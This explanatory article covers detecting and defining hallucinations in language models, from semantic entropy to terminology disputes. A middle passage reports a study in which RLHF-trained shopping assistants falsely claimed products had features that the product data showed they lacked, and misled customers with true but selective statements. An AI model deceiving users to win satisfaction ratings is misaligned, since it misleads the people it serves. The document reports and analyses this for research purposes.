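Longer texts needed a less direct procedure, because a model that rewrites a sentence of a biography may describe the person's family the first time and their profession the second, and this difference doesn't show whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. They checked the claims by hand and found 45 wrong.

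For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The program then computed the semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", it set the uncertainty to the maximum. The discrete method predicted wrong claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Another method, which asked GPT-4 repeatedly whether a claim was true, did slightly better only after both methods had discarded the most doubtful 20 percent of claims. Writing good questions was the hardest part and, according to Farquhar and colleagues, the main source of errors.

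#### Mistakes in grouping

The method depends on grouping answers correctly, and the program can wrongly separate answers or wrongly combine them. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in different groups and reported a confabulation, even though both were right. Farquhar and colleagues mention the opposite mistake in an account of the work for a wider audience. The program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, where the difference matters.

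Cost is another drawback. Sampling and comparing about five answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once.

### Later methods and newer models

Since 2024, researchers have tried to reduce the computation that detection needs, group answers less rigidly and, above all, catch errors that a model repeats. Kang and colleagues' survey compares 16 methods. On trivia, semantic entropy scored 0.80 with LLaMA-3 8B and 0.81 with GPT-4o-mini, close to the original result. On claims in biographies, it scored only 0.68 with both. A detector trained on labelled examples did better on trivia, at 0.86 and 0.85, but slightly worse on biographies. Asking GPT-4o-mini to state its confidence as a number gave the best result for its biographies, 0.72.

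*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups. This should suit pairs such as "1998" and "1 October 1998", where the second answer adds a day and month to the same year. In the paper's tests on four small models, partial membership gave better results than strict grouping on all four sets of questions. Three samples were too few for a reliable score, and more than ten added little.

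*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects hallucinations from a single answer, using the average and highest entropy of its token probabilities. Across eight question sets and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need many samples. That makes sense if repeated answers vary because the token probabilities are spread out, since that spread can be measured in a single answer.

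#### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy is 0 whenever all the samples agree, even if they agree on a mistake. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Its method replaces the probabilities with logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so the logits' overall size is lost in the conversion. Ma and colleagues argue that larger logits are a sign that a model has had more training on a subject. Their uncertainty score for a group of answers is the negative of the average logit of its tokens, scaled by the group's share of the samples.

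Across two models and two sets of questions, the new method raised AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points overall. Where all the answers had the same meaning, semantic entropy could only score 50 percent, which is no better than chance, and the new method scored between 59 and 67 percent. That is still weak, and the method requires access to logits, which companies often keep private. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a different approach, in which developers train a model to vary its answers more.

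Repeated errors seem to have become a bigger problem with newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared thirteen methods on seven datasets. Among the questions that models answered wrongly, the share with only one group of answers ranged from 39 percent for a set of ambiguous questions to 99 percent for a set of financial summaries. The table gives AUROC values for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

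| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy | Graded similarity between answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Long answers about regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
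| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Standard semantic entropy was no better than chance on four of the seven, perhaps partly because of how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of checking entailment. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and Li and Du warn that contradictory statements can have similar ones because they share a topic. Two answers that differ only in the amount on a cheque could easily end up in one group. The graded measure used the same embeddings without forming groups and did far better on the cheques and the summaries, so GPT-5.4's answers there evidently differed in ways related to its errors.

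The results differed for reading comprehension, where neither measure of agreement was much use but the token probabilities were informative. So the model often repeated its wrong answers while giving their tokens lower probability. Each dataset has only 30 to 200 questions, and on every one the best method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method. Pawar and colleagues recommend no single method. None of these detectors catches a wrong answer that a model gives every time with high probability on every token.

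### How consistent current models are

The latest models make few mistakes on easy questions, but few is not none, and a user who asks often enough will see them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 simple problems, such as counting mugs in a picture or following an arrow, in four versions each. They ran every version six times on 18 models at the providers' default settings. From these runs they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, on all four of four tries at the same version, and on all sixteen of four tries at each version:

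| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen, across four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
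| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when all sixteen tries had to succeed. The second figure reflects both random sampling and changes to the problem. Kelly and colleagues changed names, the order of clauses or details of a picture, which could change the correct answer, so the versions aren't always paraphrases.

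The middle columns show the effect of sampling alone. The gap between "at least one" and "all four" is the chance that four runs of an identical prompt include both right and wrong answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra the gap is 0.4 percentage points, so the seed almost never changes whether it succeeds on a given prompt. If each try had an independent 97.8 percent chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only 70 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 92.4 percent. For GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model, the gap is 24.5 points. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on sixteen tries came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results.

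A model may fail a prompt every time and still give different answers. Kelly and colleagues graded each run only as right or wrong, so a model that wrongly counted five mugs, then six, then three would look as consistent as one that wrongly counted five every time. DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong birthdays would also look consistent.

The problems also differ from questions about obscure facts. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and during development Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one model had failed. People found the problems easy but not trivial, answering the original versions correctly 91 percent of the time. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with failures in 78 of 108 runs. The other three versions together had only 11 failures. Random sampling can't explain this pattern, because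 each model's draws are independent of the others'.

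## Whether arbitrary answers should count as hallucinations

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" to mean answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, but an answer can be one without the other. An evaluator can tell whether an answer is wrong by checking it once, but has to run the model again to find out whether it is arbitrary.

### The four combinations

| | Same meaning under every seed | Meaning changes with the seed |
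|---|---|---|
| Right | Fado is the national music of Portugal | Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C |
| Wrong | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D |

When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 which country has fado as its national music, every sampled answer was Portugal. The claim about the Great Wall is an example of a popular myth that a model can learn from its training text and repeat whatever the random seed. The two answers about sotorasib came from identical instructions, so a user who received "G12C" got the correct answer by luck.

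An answer can be right or wrong on its own, but whether it is arbitrary depends on how the model answers the same question over many runs. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 described it in different runs as a regulator of a cell-growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, genetic recombination and lipid metabolism. STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, so the last description is close. But a reader who saw only that description could not know that the model might as easily have given one of the others.

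Arbitrariness is also a matter of degree. A model that answers "G12C" 99 times out of 100 is more reliable than one that does so 6 times out of 10, and any cut-off between stable and arbitrary answers has to be chosen. Even when a model's answers vary, a right answer is lucky only if some of the likely alternatives are wrong.

In a blog post about their work, Farquhar and colleagues say a "key test" of confabulation is whether the model gives a different answer under a different seed. The lucky "G12C" meets that test, but it is correct, so it isn't a confabulation under the definition in their paper.

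### How the standard definition treats them

If the evaluator uses world knowledge as the source, the myth and the bad guess in the table are both hallucinations, and the well-learned fact and the lucky guess are not. The label therefore doesn't separate guesses from learned answers.

A lucky guess can still count as a hallucination when the model is working from a document. If a model summarizes an article that doesn't give a politician's month of birth and adds "March", the addition is an extrinsic hallucination even if March is correct. The definition therefore misses lucky guesses mainly when the model answers from memory.

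How many it misses depends on the number of plausible answers. Suppose a model knows 80 percent of the answers on a test and guesses the rest, choosing evenly among m options. The share of answers that are wrong is

0.2 × (1 − 1/m)

The model's hallucination rate is 10 percent for yes-or-no questions, about 18 percent for months of birth and nearly 20 percent for birthdays, even though it guesses equally often in all three cases. Repeating the questions would expose the guessing in each case.

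### The case for sorting by cause

Farquhar and colleagues call it "unhelpful" to combine distinct mechanisms in one broad category. They leave learned misconceptions and reasoning failures out of their study, and also mention falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward. They see no reason to expect all of these to share one mechanism, and expect them to need different solutions. A system that detects variation between answers can refuse a question about sotorasib or look up the answer, but it would miss the myth about the Great Wall.

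An experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, shows why the cause matters when a developer tries to fix an error. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In their version, the training rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models played a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the product data showed that the cheapest item had it, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. For Llama-3-8b, a small model, the shares of cases in which the assistant claimed that the item had the feature were as follows:

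| What the product data showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the product data is the source, the claims in the second row are extrinsic hallucinations and those in the third are intrinsic. A developer who knew only that the hallucination rate had risen might give the assistant better product data. That would do little to prevent the errors in the third row, because the assistant already had the correct information, and the developer would have to change the reward instead.

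Liang and colleagues also tried to measure whether the models' claims followed their "beliefs". They asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. With y equal to 1 if the model claimed the statement was true and 0 if it claimed it was false, their "Bullshit Index" is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs, or consistently reverse them as a liar's would, and near 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had not become much more confused about the truth, but had become less committed to reporting it. An honest mistake, such as a learned myth, would leave the index low.

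The models are small and old, and training for immediate satisfaction is an especially bad incentive, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current assistants. The "belief" is also just another output, obtained by asking a different question. Still, the experiment gives a developer some evidence about why an answer is wrong, which a count of false claims can't provide.

Arbitrariness is weak evidence of what caused a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave varying counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", though not because it lacked a fact, so failures of reasoning can also vary with the random seed. An evaluator who sorts answers into arbitrary and stable ones still has to find out what caused the errors.

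### The case for judging the output

A wrong dose misleads a doctor in the same way whether the model guessed it or learned it from a bad web page, which is the most obvious reason to keep both errors in one category. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the risk in terms of people being misled. Its example is a false summary of patient records that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

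When many people ask the same question, though, arbitrary and stable errors do different harm. Only some of them get an arbitrary error, and they may discover it by asking again, whereas everyone gets a stable error, and asking again seems to confirm it. NIST warns of a related problem, that failures become correlated when many institutions use the same model for decisions such as hiring and lending.

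Looking only for false or unsupported claims also misses some harm. Liang and colleagues measured how badly customers chose after talking to the shopping assistant. True but misleading statements did about as much damage as unverified claims before RLHF, and considerably more after it. An assistant that praises an investment fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk may not have hallucinated. So harm justifies treating arbitrary and stable errors as equally serious, but it doesn't distinguish hallucinations from other ways of misleading people.

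The practical argument for an output-based definition is more convincing. Someone who finds a non-existent paper in a bibliography usually can't rerun the model that produced it, and may not know which model it was. Even a researcher with full access needs many runs to measure variation, and some estimate of the model's beliefs to detect an incentive error. But anyone with the output and the source can check for unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues think explaining the mechanism helps in choosing remedies, but they want to settle what counts as a hallucination first, so that results from different tests are comparable.

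### What a fixed seed changes

A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question, which is another argument against making arbitrariness part of the definition. Such a model may still be arbitrary, depending on how the developer made it consistent.

Suppose the developer fixes the seed and nothing else in the computation varies. If that seed produces "G12D", everyone who types the question about sotorasib gets the wrong protein, and people who can't change the seed can no longer reveal any variation by repeating the question. But "G12D" is as arbitrary as before, because another seed would still have produced another answer and the developer had no medical reason to prefer that seed.

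If the software always picks the most likely token, the seed has no effect. But a repeatable answer can still depend on other irrelevant details, such as a trivial feature of the prompt. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, inserting a single token could make a translation system hallucinate even when it always picked the most likely token.

In the birth-month example, the model might also answer "March" however the question is worded. That answer would then be stable by any practical test, but it would still be a guess. A rule that counted only arbitrary errors as hallucinations would let the developer reduce the model's hallucination rate by changing the sampling settings, without correcting any answers. It seems better to count arbitrary and stable errors together and report separately how much the answers vary and at what temperature.

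### Definitions that depend on the process

Some researchers go further and let the way a model produced an answer decide whether it is a hallucination. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, include some correct answers. They call an answer a "procedural hallucination" if everything in it is true but the model reached it by flawed reasoning or without support from its training data. If D is the set of all true statements about the world, X the facts in the training data, and a the answer, their condition is

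statements(a) ⊆ D, and x ⊭ s for every s in statements(a) and every x in X

Li and colleagues consider an answer in which every statement is true but no single training example supports any of them. They argue that such an answer is correct only by coincidence, which makes the model unreliable even when it is right.

They have a point about reliability, but the formula doesn't isolate lucky answers. Suppose one training text names a violinist's mother and another gives the mother's birthplace as Oslo. A model that combines them to say where the violinist's mother was born has reasoned soundly, but neither text alone supports the conclusion, so the answer counts as a procedural hallucination. A guessed birthday doesn't count if the answer also includes one fact from the training data, because the formula requires every statement to lack support. The lucky "G12C" wouldn't count either if any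 training text names the right protein. The formula also has no term for flawed reasoning, although the verbal definition includes it.

Counting arbitrary answers as hallucinations even when they are correct also conflicts with Li and colleagues' general definition, under which a hallucination is a response outside the set of correct or acceptable ones. Lucky answers do make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, but an evaluator can address that by repeating the question, without calling a true answer a hallucination.

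In 2024 the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit", a label they apply to all four combinations. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for the truth, like that of a student bluffing through an essay. They reason that if a chatbot has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is to produce convincing text. Either way, the same process produces its true and false statements. They call this "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for speakers who also try to mislead the audience about what they are doing.

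Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that this view has implausible implications. A shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025), objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, whereas an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to its truth but isn't bullshitting anyone. This objection works against the "hard" version but not the "soft" one, which doesn't require a motive. Routledge's comparison with a compass is more effective. A compass needle responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps a walker find north. Similarly, a model that completes "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" with the most likely word produces a true sentence.

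Hicks and colleagues could accept the comparison, since they allow that a bullshitter may be right more often than chance. But users need to know which answers to trust, and a label that fits both "Portugal" and "G12D" doesn't help them decide. Hicks and colleagues also predicted that the word "hallucination" would encourage people to fix a model's inputs, an approach they thought had achieved little. But the models Farquhar and colleagues tested made few mistakes when given relevant passages, so better inputs evidently can make a large difference.

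*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to RLHF, arguing that it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, while truth "carries no gradient". This is close to what happened to the shopping assistant, but it goes too far as a general account. People who rate answers can mark down falsehoods they recognize, and the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized for rewarding guesses also reward right answers.

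Liu and colleagues would narrow the category by reserving "hallucination" for output that reflects a wrong picture of the world. They exclude "incentive or reward errors", in which a model may "know it is uncertain" but answers confidently because of its training or prompt. The distinction has some practical use. If a web agent's picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button, training it to admit uncertainty would prevent a false claim, but the agent still couldn't submit the form.

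However, their formal test checks only for a false claim, so it can't exclude incentive errors. When the shopping assistant promises a feature that the product lacks, the test counts the promise as a hallucination even if the model's internal picture of the product is correct. Liu and colleagues also write that a model with an excellent internal picture could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements under partial information", which looks much like the error they exclude. And if Kalai and colleagues are right that grading encourages guessing, many familiar hallucinations are partly incentive errors, perhaps including DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays. A definition that excluded those would be of little help to most people who use the word.

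### The dispute over names

Critics of the word "hallucination" object that it treats software as if it had a mind. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called its popularity "appalling", partly because it makes plain errors sound like quirks. The journalist Benj Edwards pointed out in 2023 that the word may help companies blame the model for faults they are responsible for. Edwards preferred "confabulation", the psychological term for filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive.

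Hicks and colleagues replied that "confabulation" is also a human term, and that it suggests the model does something unusual only when it is wrong. The sotorasib example supports the second point, because the same sampling procedure produces both "G12C" and "G12D". But "bullshit" is no more neutral, since it describes an attitude towards the truth and is an accusation in ordinary speech. Routledge prefers words for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations without any basis. "Fabrication" fits an invented court case better than a miscopied year, and it can suggest intent.

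In 2026 the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie proposed replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output", which avoids attributing a mind to the model. But the phrase would also cover insults and bad formatting, so researchers would still need a word for unsupported claims. Farquhar and colleagues accept that people should use metaphors like "hallucination" carefully, but think the term became popular because it points to something important. Liu and colleagues consider it too well established to replace.

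NIST chose "confabulation" as its general term and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial. It notes the objection that those two words anthropomorphize AI, without applying it to "confabulation". Its definition covers confidently stated false content that may mislead users, as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements. It doesn't require the answer to vary, so NIST's confabulations include the stable errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude. For confident answers from memory, the main terms apply as follows:

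| Term and criterion | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Arbitrary and wrong | Arbitrary and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: unfaithful to the source, here world knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confabulation: wrong and arbitrary | No | No | Yes | No |
| Confabulation: confidently stated and false | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bullshit: produced without concern for truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

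International standards bodies may settle on different wording. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, went to a vote between August and November 2025. The iTeh Standards catalogue summarizes hallucination in the draft as producing content "not directly grounded in source data". "Source data" could mean the training data or a document in the prompt. Either way, the test is whether the data support the content, not whether the content is true. A correctly guessed birthday that appears in neither the training data nor the document would therefore be a hallucination, though it would not be a confabulation under NIST's main criterion.
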